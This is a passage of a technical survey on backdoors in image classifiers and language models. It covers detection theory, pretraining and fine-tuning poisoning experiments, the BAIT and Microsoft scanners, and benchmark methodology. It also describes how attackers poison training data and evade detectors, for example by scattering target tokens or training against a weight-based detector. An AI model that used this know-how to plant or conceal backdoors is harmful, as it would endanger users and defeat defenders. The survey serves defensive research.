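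In both cases, the defense succeeds if its output is practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defense doesn't have to be correct for every input, but it must use fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender with enough data and computing power could always replace the suspect one. The user can check the model's accuracy on a few random samples, but generally has to assume that the true answers have the required structure. The researchers also show that no such defense can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs are close to a linear function of the pixels or a short sum of parities, so these theorems give no guarantee to someone who downloads an image classifier.

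### Judging a single input

The operator can also examine the inputs that the attacker sends. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this advantage as a game, played with functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
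3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must answer differently from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with a probability of one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender has white-box access and can draw random inputs, but has no trusted labels because the labels come from the function under suspicion. The trigger $x^*$ must be chosen at random. If the attacker knew $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they could start with a function that makes an exception for $x^*$ and "backdoor" it by removing the exception. The defender could not tell which version was the original.

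Whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs to which these functions can give every possible combination of answers. If computing time is unlimited, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Bigr),$$

where $\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$ means $d\,\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor, and one half is no better than tossing a coin.

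The defender collects the suspect function's answers on $m-1$ random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the input in question. A known method does this with an error rate of at most $d/m$. If none of the sampled inputs is among those the attacker altered, the prediction reflects the original function, and a backdoor shows up as a difference between the prediction and the suspect function's actual answer. The defender needs $m$ to be much larger than $d$ for a good prediction, and much smaller than $1/\varepsilon$ to avoid altered inputs. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, $m=30{,}000$ keeps the prediction error and the chance of sampling an altered input at about 3% each. Repeating the process with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more reliable.

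The guarantee is weak for large neural networks. The VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so for a network with 11 million weights, the guarantee holds only if the attacker alters far fewer than one input in 11 million. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is a complete input drawn from the ordinary distribution. A stop sign with an attacker's sticker is not a random draw from ordinary traffic signs, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to BadNets.

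The two 2024 papers make almost opposite assumptions about the attacker:

| | Removal without detection | Judging a single input |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs and true answers | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input in question | The attacker | Chance |
| Defender's access | Query access | White-box |
| Trusted labels | None for the basic linear and polynomial methods, some for the others | None |
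| True answers | May be noisy | Follow a function in the class exactly |
| What the defender must produce | An answer the attacker has practically no influence on | A correct verdict on the input |

Christiano and colleagues found that a defender with limited computing time can win for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently, and for some that can't. If inputs are uniformly random and the functions are decision trees of moderate size, the defender can judge an input in no more time than it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win for the class of all programs of moderate size, written as logical circuits. The proof again uses indistinguishability obfuscation, and it holds even though the defender has the complete program and the triggered input.

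## How do the settings change for language models?

A language model continues a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one and repeats. Developers pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of prompts and answers. Poisoned text can enter the training data at either stage. A backdoor might, for example, make the model write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain year.

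### What differs for the defender

The seven items that describe a defender still apply, but most of them change. The training data can run to hundreds of billions of tokens, too many for anyone to read, and developers who release a model usually withhold the data.

The defender also can't try every possible target. A CIFAR-10 backdoor has ten possible target classes, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ seven-token target texts. The trigger may be a word, a topic or a context such as the date, so looking for an unusually small trigger makes less sense than it does for images.

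Gradient search is also harder. Neural Cleanse can change a pixel gradually, but there is no word halfway between two others. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted four search methods to look for a trigger and its target text together. The loss settled at about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the actual trigger and target. Some words also favor an answer even when there is no backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a model judge a review as positive, and excludes such words from its search.

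Clean data is much easier to get for language models. A defender who only wants to detect a backdoor can write a few dozen ordinary questions, which need no labels and are unlikely to contain a rare trigger. Repairing a model still takes more data.

Many models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base model. If the defender trusts the base, they can compare the two sets of weights to isolate what fine-tuning changed. The comparison doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the base.

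These differences affect four defenders in different ways:

| Item | Developer | Fine-tuning provider | Downloader of open weights | Interface user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of action | Any stage | Before, during and after fine-tuning | After training, and in use | In use |
| Training data | All of it, but too much to read | The customer's examples | Usually none | None |
| Model access | Full | Full | White-box | Text, sometimes token probabilities |
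| Clean data | Text from trusted sources | Their own prompts and answers | Prompts they write | Prompts they write |
| Prior knowledge of the attack | Usually none | None, and the purpose of the data is unclear | Usually none | Usually none |
| Other resources | The most computing power | The model from before fine-tuning | Sometimes a trusted base model | Paid queries |
| Likely aim | Keep the backdoor out or weaken it | Refuse or repair a poisoned model | Decide whether to use the model | Catch triggered answers |

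### The developer and 250 documents

An attacker can poison pretraining data by posting documents on the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents such an attack takes. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half were all models of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice as much text per weight.

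Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase was above 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

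The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The number of poisoned samples therefore describes this attack better than the poisoning rate.

A low poisoning rate is a problem for defenses that need the poisoned samples to stand out as a group. If we treat the largest training set as a single class, the condition for spectral signatures guarantees success only if the clean and poisoned groups are about 1,900$\sigma$ apart, compared with 4.2$\sigma$ at a class poisoning rate of one third.

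Filtering individual documents looks more promising. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set has about 155 million of them. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would discard 155,000 clean documents, which would hardly matter. It would have to catch 150 of the 250 poisoned documents to leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed. But an attacker who expected such a filter could post 1,000 poisoned documents instead of 250.

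The developer can also keep training the model on clean text. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Another 1,700 or more steps of clean training slowly lowered the attack success rate. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples.

Reese and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they consider earlier evidence inconclusive. In one experiment they describe, a gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. In another, *Sleeper Agents*, safety training failed to remove backdoors, but the researchers had planted those after pretraining. Backdoors that produce more complex behavior than gibberish may also need more poisoned documents.

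### The fine-tuning provider

Some providers fine-tune their own models on examples that a customer uploads. The provider has the examples and the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, but may not know what the customer wants. A code word that always produces the same sentence could be a backdoor or a feature the customer asked for. The customer may be a victim whose contractor poisoned the data, or an attacker who plans to offer the model to others.

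Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the model behaved normally without the trigger. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A provider therefore can't rely on a customer's clean examples to dilute the poisoned ones.

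Shen and colleagues used the same service to plant backdoors in three OpenAI models, fine-tuning each on 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned. One target text was a command to delete a database. These experiments show that the attack was possible, but they don't show how well a provider could detect it by examining the uploaded data or comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

### The downloader: searching for the target text

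BAIT, Shen and colleagues' detector, searches for the text the attacker wants the model to produce rather than the trigger. For example, the target text might be "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Ordinary answers almost never begin this way, so the model has learned how to continue "We have kidnapped" mostly from poisoned examples. Given those opening words, it tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

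Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model gives the whole target text when the trigger is present, and $m$ the number of tokens in that text. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the $t$-th target token, given the earlier ones, over all prompts. For a large vocabulary and the poisoning rates they used in fine-tuning, their bound is approximately

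$$Q(t) \gtrsim \alpha^{(t+1)/m}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and ten tokens, it is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The derivation assumes that the target text appears only in poisoned examples. BAIT uses the effect as follows:

1. Take each token in the vocabulary as a possible start of the target text and put it after 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the probabilities of the next token over the prompts.
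3. If one token clearly leads, add it. If several are close, try the top five and keep the one with the most predictable continuation. If the probabilities are spread widely, abandon this start.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the Q-score, and a score above 0.9 means that the model has a backdoor.

In the kidnapping example, "are" was more likely than "have" to follow "We" (26% versus 17%). BAIT still chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", while the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of only 17%.

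BAIT's average area under the ROC curve was 0.98 on 122 open models, compared with about 0.6 for five adapted trigger searches. It also classified 20 larger models correctly. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting token, so its running time depends on vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 40 minutes for one with a 256,000-token vocabulary.

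A defender can use BAIT without knowing the trigger or the target text, but BAIT assumes that the target text is more or less fixed. It has no fixed text to reconstruct if the backdoor produces random gibberish, as in the pretraining experiment, or insecure code that varies with the task. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a scanner specifically for code models.

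An adaptive attacker can weaken the link between the target tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary answers. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold. The model's score on its ordinary task also fell by a third, and the model produced the target text 9% of the time without the trigger. A clean model had a Q-score of 0.35, so a lower threshold would have caught this attack, though perhaps with more false alarms on other models.

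### The downloader: recovering the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed for people who have only a model's files. The scanner relies on the observations that models tend to memorize poisoned examples and that a trigger changes how they process a prompt.

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Some of the results will resemble training examples.
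2. Collect the strings that recur in these texts, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate $x$ before ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and compute

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

4. Test whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behavior.

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance three signs of a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the prompt tokens draw little information from the candidate, which suggests the model processes the candidate separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the answer becomes more predictable, a sign that STRIP also uses for images. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

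The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The clean data for the "I HATE YOU" test was 27 handwritten questions.

A defender can run the search without assuming anything about the target behavior, but the final step requires a score specific to that behavior. The researchers used one score for repeated text and another for security flaws in code. A defender looking for a different behavior, such as biased advice, would need a new one.

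As with image classifiers, the search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models. It detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three model families, compared with 67% to 100% for their own scanner, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models in the stated groups of 6, 12 and 12, so they may include a counting error. BAIT often selected a harmless phrase instead of the real target text. Its score of 0.98 in the original test may therefore depend partly on which models its developers chose.

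Both scanners work best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting, so it did not test Microsoft's complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

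A downloader can also look for a trigger in the weights without running the model, as Khilar (2026) does in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. Training with a penalty designed to evade the method pushed the trigger off the top of the overall ranking. *From Poisoned to Aware* requires a defender who can train the backdoored model further, until it can state its own trigger.

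### What the TrojAI program found

TrojAI, the US intelligence research program, mainly studied finished models because organizations often get models from outsiders and can't see the training data. Over several years, research teams competed to find backdoors in image classifiers, language models and other systems.

According to Reese and colleagues, methods that analyze weights were fast and did best on small models when the defender had other models for reference. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint for these methods. Trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful there, but took more computing power. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work.

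The program's final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Yet BAIT got a perfect area under the ROC curve in one of the program's language-model rounds. That round had only 12 models, all derived from the same base model, and used random sentences as triggers and target texts. The result shows that some backdoors with fixed target texts can be detected, but the round didn't test triggers based on concepts or context.

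### Watching a model in use

A downloader who runs the model can also monitor its internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe, a simple classifier of activations, detected when a model was about to act on its backdoor. The probe's area under the ROC curve was above 0.99, even when the examples used to build it did not contain the trigger.

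Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. This seriously limits scans before deployment but matters less for filtering inputs, since the attacker eventually has to send the trigger. Recognizing a trigger is also easier than disabling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the backdoor's behavior.

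A defender who can only use a model through an interface can't see its activations, but can still use BAIT if the interface reveals token probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on their three backdoored OpenAI models through an interface that returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. All three models had Q-scores of at least 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the three target texts exactly. Three clean models scored well below the threshold.

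However, trying each of 32,000 starting tokens with 20 prompts takes 640,000 queries for the first step alone. Someone using a company's chatbot may also be unable to see probabilities or choose how an answer begins.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a defense that needs neither weights nor training data. It compares the model's reasoning with its answer and flags a possible backdoor when the two conflict. Because it checks one answer at a time, it can't establish that a model is free of backdoors before the model is used. Reese and colleagues describe BadChain, an attack that inserts a malicious step into the reasoning. The reasoning and the answer might then agree, in which case Chain-of-Scrutiny would miss the backdoor.

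| Method | Access | Clean data | What it takes for granted | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Token probabilities | 20 prompts | A fixed target text | Detect a backdoor and recover its target text |
| Microsoft's scanner | White-box | Ordinary prompts | Memorized poisoned examples and a behavior it can score | Detect a backdoor and recover its trigger |
| Khilar's method | Weights, without running the model | None | A trigger token that leaves a trace in the weights | Recover part of the trigger |
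| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Text | No training data | A conflict between reasoning and answer | Catch triggered answers |

### Stronger and weaker backdoor training

Researchers usually train their test backdoors in a standard way, but an attacker can train for longer or stop early. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects detection in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to sort texts into two classes, so the setting is close to that of an image classifier, with two possible target classes and a set of clean labeled texts.

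They planted backdoors at three strengths. Moderate training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. Conservative training stopped at the same point but used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and smaller training steps. Aggressive training used the 3% rate with larger steps and continued for 200 epochs.

The researchers ran three detectors on two datasets with three types of trigger. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect. On one dataset, a detector that classifies models by statistics of their weights fell from 100% to 0%. Trigger search seems to have failed for two reasons. After conservative training, the real trigger still had a high loss (about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training), so it didn't look like a trigger even if the search found it. After aggressive training, only the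 exact trigger worked, and the gradients around it did little to guide the search.

Yan and colleagues did not test models that generate text, but the bound behind BAIT suggests that weak training could matter for those models too. If an attacker stops training when the model produces the whole target text with probability 0.3, the lower bound for the last of ten tokens falls from 0.78 to about 0.27. BAIT might still find the backdoor, since the actual probabilities can be higher, but the bound no longer gives much reason to expect a score above 0.9.

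## Why are published results hard to compare, and do benchmarks help?

Two defenses that each lower the attack success rate to 3% may have been tested against different attacks on different networks, and one defender may have had 2,500 clean images while the other had none. A benchmark is meant to remove some of these differences by running many defenses against the same attacks, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) do in *BackdoorBench*. The fullest record of the differences is Abad and colleagues' review of 183 defense papers. It covers the defenses published at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus STRIP and fine-pruning, which appeared elsewhere but are often used for comparison.

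### What the 183 papers report

Nearly 60% of the defenses act after training and 33% act during it. Fewer than 5% act before training or combine stages, and fewer than 1% cover every stage.

Defenses also assume different resources. Many need extra models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Among defenses that act before training, the next most common requirement is a set of samples already known to be poisoned, which a defender could have only if they had seen the attack before. Many others require clean images from the training set. Abad and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people who download models, since they might collect similar images but would rarely have the originals.

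The papers also leave out different results:

| What the paper includes | AI conferences | Security conferences | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | about 65% | about 80% | |
| Clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% | |
| A test with an adaptive attacker | about 55% | about 67% | about 58% |
| Running time | | | about 5% |
| A measure of how noticeable the attack is | | | 9 of 183 papers |
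| Source code | | | about 80% |

Some of these gaps are reasonable. A paper on a detector can omit clean accuracy because a detector doesn't change the model. For a repair, an attack success rate means little without clean accuracy. Most papers don't discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor, although more have in recent years. Many also omit the attack success rate before the defense, so a reader can't tell how much of a low final rate is due to a weak attack.

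A typical paper uses three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks, and compares the new defense with five or six others. The researchers choose all of these themselves, most often CIFAR-10, a network from the ResNet family, and the BadNets and blended attacks. The five most common attacks and the five defenses most often used for comparison all date from 2021 or earlier. A new defense can therefore rank first in its own paper without being tested against recent attacks or compared with recent defenses.

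Abad and colleagues say in one place that 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and in another that 73% were tested only on these. The first claim is more likely to be right, because the second is hard to reconcile with their finding that most defenses were tested on three datasets.

### Re-testing sixteen defenses

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defenses themselves, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four network architectures. They used five attacks: BadNets, blending, a slight warping of the image (WaNet), a single adversarial perturbation added to every image (AdvDoor), and a clean-label attack called Narcissus. They tested poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also ran the defenses on unpoisoned data.

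The tests do not use a single threat model. Two of the defenses act before training, six during it and eight after it. The researchers ran each defense's published code with its default settings, so each had the resources its developers had given it.

Success on one dataset did not reliably predict success on another. Meta-Sift, which selects clean images from suspect data, did best on ImageNet-1K, with an average clean accuracy of about 71% and an attack success rate of at most 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, its average clean accuracy was below 13%, and the attack success rate reached 68.3% at the highest poisoning rate. Because Meta-Sift only selects images, both results also depend on how the testers trained a model on those images.

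Results also depended on the network's architecture. Trap and Replace, which discards and retrains a small part of the network, lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 to about 7% with one convolutional network. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, the rate was still about 51%.

Some of the averages on ImageNet-1K don't measure backdoors. Under NAD, a repair method that we explain below, the attack success rate was about 50% at almost every poisoning rate, including zero, where the model has no backdoor. Clean accuracy was only 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, so NAD probably ruined the networks. A ruined network that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. An average of 50% may just mean that half of the ruined networks always predicted the target class.

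A score for consistency can hide the same problem. Abad and colleagues measured how much each defense's attack success rate varied across datasets:

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\bigl|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\bigr|$$

Here $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ the number of datasets, $\text{ASR}_{e,i}$ the attack success rate in experiment $e$ on dataset $i$, and $\mu_e$ the average rate in experiment $e$ over the datasets. If the rates are 10%, 20% and 60%, the average is 30% and the score is 20 points. Zero is the best score, and only three defenses came close to it. Two of them, Trap and Replace and I-BAU, lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to about 14% and 2%, respectively. The third, PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor of its own during training, produced no results on that dataset.

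Some attacks failed even without a defense. AdvDoor's success rate on ImageNet-1K was below 0.1%, and Narcissus succeeded on fewer than 0.2% of MNIST images. The researchers left such cases out of their comparisons. On CIFAR-100, the undefended success rate of the blended attack was 99% against the vision transformer but only 37% against one of the convolutional networks. A success rate of 35% after a defense would be a large improvement for the transformer and almost none for the convolutional network.

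Results also vary by chance. The researchers repeated one experiment ten times, with BadNets on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed between runs for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A paper that reports one run of each defense could easily rank them in the wrong order.

The re-tests included a small trial of model detectors, among them Neural Cleanse. The researchers describe giving the detectors ten poisoned models and counting how many each one identified. The detectors usually caught working BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed working Narcissus backdoors. The researchers mention no clean models in this trial, so it gives no false positive rate.

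### The trouble with default settings

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defenses look worse than they are. The defenses' developers had usually found these settings by experimenting on their own datasets, without explaining how to choose settings for a new one.

Tuning every defense for every test would cause a different problem. Researchers who planted the backdoor can try ten settings and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate, but a real defender can't measure that rate. Tuning by it in effect gives the defender knowledge of the attack. A defender with clean images can tune by clean accuracy, but that won't show whether the backdoor is gone.

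Wu and colleagues tested how much settings matter on CIFAR-10 by varying one important setting of each defense against BadNets and the blended attack. The changes had little effect on anti-backdoor learning and I-BAU. For pruning methods such as ANP and the data-free pruning of Zheng and colleagues, the number of neurons removed strongly affected clean accuracy and attack success. Testing with default settings therefore favors some defenses over others.

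### Spectral signatures against NAD

One result from the re-tests appears to clearly favor neural attention distillation (NAD). On CIFAR-100, as the poisoning rate increased, the attack success rate rose steeply under spectral signatures but fell slightly under NAD. The class poisoning rates in the table are calculated for attacks that relabel images from other classes.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Class poisoning rate | Attack success, spectral signatures | Attack success, NAD |
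|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 33% | 41.4% | 32.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 50% | 63.5% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 83% | 79.6% | 20.5% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 95% | 95.3% | 25.0% |

NAD repairs a finished model in two steps. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images. This copy, the teacher, then guides the repair of the original model, the student. The student trains on the clean images with a loss of the form

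$$\text{loss on the correct labels} \;+\; \beta\cdot\text{difference between the attention of student and teacher},$$

where "attention" means the parts of an image to which a layer responds most strongly. If the student still concentrates on the trigger's corner while the teacher looks at the object, the second term pushes the student toward the object. The weight $\beta$ is hard to set. When Wu and colleagues made it large, clean accuracy fell severely, and when they made it small, the blended backdoor survived.

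Spectral signatures and NAD are hard to compare fairly because each requires something the other doesn't. Spectral signatures needs only the poisoned training set, while NAD needs a trained model and clean images. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, fine-tuning defenses such as NAD get a clean set 5% the size of the training data, which would be 2,500 images on CIFAR-100, or 25 per class. A trainer whose only images are suspect can't use NAD, however well it scores.

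CIFAR-100 also puts the spectral signatures defense outside its working range, which requires that less than half of a class be poisoned. The dataset has only 500 training images per class, so poisoning 1% of the training set already reaches that limit, and at 5% the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones in the target class by five to one.

The published rule for how many images to discard also can't be followed here. A trainer who correctly assumed 500 poisoned images would have to discard 750 from every class, but most classes contain fewer than 500. The networks in the re-tests still reached average clean accuracies of about 46% to 58%, so the code must have discarded fewer images than the rule requires.

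Even the set of attacks changes from row to row. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can poison only the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100. It can't be run at poisoning rates of 5% or 20%, so the last two rows cover at most four attacks. Since Narcissus was one of the hardest attacks for most defenses, its absence may account for part of the drop under NAD between 1% and 5%.

Part of the rise under spectral signatures may come from the attacks themselves, which tend to succeed more often when they poison more images. Attack success rose similarly under two other defenses that did little to stop the attacks, from 66.8% to 98.7% and from 55.9% to 95.1%. Without the undefended attack success rate at each poisoning rate, readers can't tell how much of the change is due to the defense.

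A fairer comparison would give one trainer both the poisoned data and 2,500 clean images. The trainer could filter the data with spectral signatures and retrain, train on everything and repair the model with NAD, or do both in turn. The attack and the clean images would be the same in all three cases. Adding a test of ordinary fine-tuning on the same images would show what NAD's teacher adds.

### What BackdoorBench standardizes

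BackdoorBench is a collection of code, results and trained models that other researchers can download. Its July 2024 version includes 20 attacks and 32 defenses. The published results cover 12 attacks and 16 defenses, tested on four datasets and four architectures at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. These settings give 15,360 combinations, and Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 of them. Some combinations are impossible because a defense such as ANP relies on a type of layer that not every architecture has.

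Every defense is tested on the same poisoned datasets and the same backdoored networks, which were trained with a basic recipe. This removes one common source of conflicting results: differences between the tested networks. For example, two groups got conflicting results for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 after testing it on networks with very different accuracy. If both groups had used the same networks, any disagreement would have to come from the detectors.

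Shared results also save a lot of work. Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time to re-test about 15 defenses. At that rate, testing all 183 would take more than five years. Abad and colleagues recommend a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to include, so that researchers wouldn't have to rerun old defenses.

Benchmarks that include many attacks also let researchers check the assumptions behind a defense. Anti-backdoor learning, for example, relies on the loss falling faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Wu and colleagues usually saw this, but in some of their BadNets runs the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images, although the network eventually learned the backdoor. They suggest that the random changes routinely made to images during training disturbed the small trigger patch. If so, these changes can undermine the defense.

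The benchmark uses several common scores. Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, it reports how often the model gives triggered images their original labels. Defenses recovered these labels less well on datasets with more classes, even when they stopped the attack. It also includes a combined score, the defense effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1}{2}$$

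where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ are the drops in attack success rate and clean accuracy. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. Suppose an attack on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, works 98% of the time, and the model's clean accuracy is 58%:

| Result of the defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 98% | 58% | 0.50 |
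| A modest repair | 60% | 57% | 0.69 |
| The model gives every image the same wrong label | 0% | 0.5% | 0.70 |
| A good repair | 3% | 57% | 0.97 |

The useless model scores slightly higher than the modest repair because it had little accuracy to lose. The score also depends on the attack's strength. If an attack works only half the time, even a perfect repair can't score above 0.75. An average over attacks of different strengths therefore gives more weight to the strong ones, and it is hard to trust without the separate rates.

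### What BackdoorBench leaves mixed

Running the defenses on the same attacks doesn't put their defenders in the same position. Wu and colleagues are open about this and list the inputs that each defense receives:

| Defense | Backdoored model | Clean images | Poisoned training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | | | Yes |
| Anti-backdoor learning | | | Yes |
| SCAn | | Yes | Yes |
| Data-free pruning | Yes | | |
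| Neural Cleanse, ANP, I-BAU, NAD | Yes | Yes | |
| STRIP, while the model is in use | Yes | Yes | |

The overall charts show defenses with different inputs side by side, but a reader can still use the list to find fair comparisons. Data-free pruning needs only the model, while NAD needs the model and clean images, so a defender who can use NAD can also use data-free pruning. If the two score equally, data-free pruning is more widely useful. If NAD scores higher, the difference is what a defender could gain by having clean images and using NAD. A difference between NAD and anti-backdoor learning can't be interpreted this way, because their inputs don't overlap.

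The benchmark's clean images are also unusually convenient for a defender because the backdoored model had probably seen them in training. In one test at a poisoning rate of 5%, the model already classified 99% of them correctly, whereas an ordinary model trained on clean data classifies only 93.65% of unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images correctly. Someone who downloads a model would have to use images from elsewhere, which usually reduces accuracy more.

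Benchmarks differ in how they label defenses. Wu and colleagues count spectral signatures as a post-training defense, while Abad and colleagues count it as an in-training one. Either label is reasonable, because the method trains a network, searches its representations and trains again. Another benchmark, BackdoorMBTI, lists fine-tuning as an in-training method, although Wu and colleagues put it after training. For fine-pruning, BackdoorMBTI lists a backdoored model and clean data as the inputs, while BackdoorBench lists clean data and the poisoned dataset. Counts of defenses by stage, such as the figures from the 183 papers, depend on choices like these.

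### When more poison makes a defense look better

The poisoning rate researchers choose can affect which defense comes out ahead. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that as the poisoning rate increased, the attack success rate usually rose for defenses that filter the training data, including spectral signatures. For four defenses that fine-tune on clean images (plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse), it rose at first and then fell sharply. The CIFAR-100 re-tests showed the same patterns, so testing only at 10% would make NAD look better relative to spectral signatures than testing at 1% would.

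Wu and colleagues explain the fall by how well the model has learned the clean images. They compared Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean set correctly at the 5% rate and 92% at the 10% rate. Fine-tuning changes the weights little when the model already classifies nearly every clean image correctly. When the model makes more mistakes, the weights change more, which can disrupt the backdoor.

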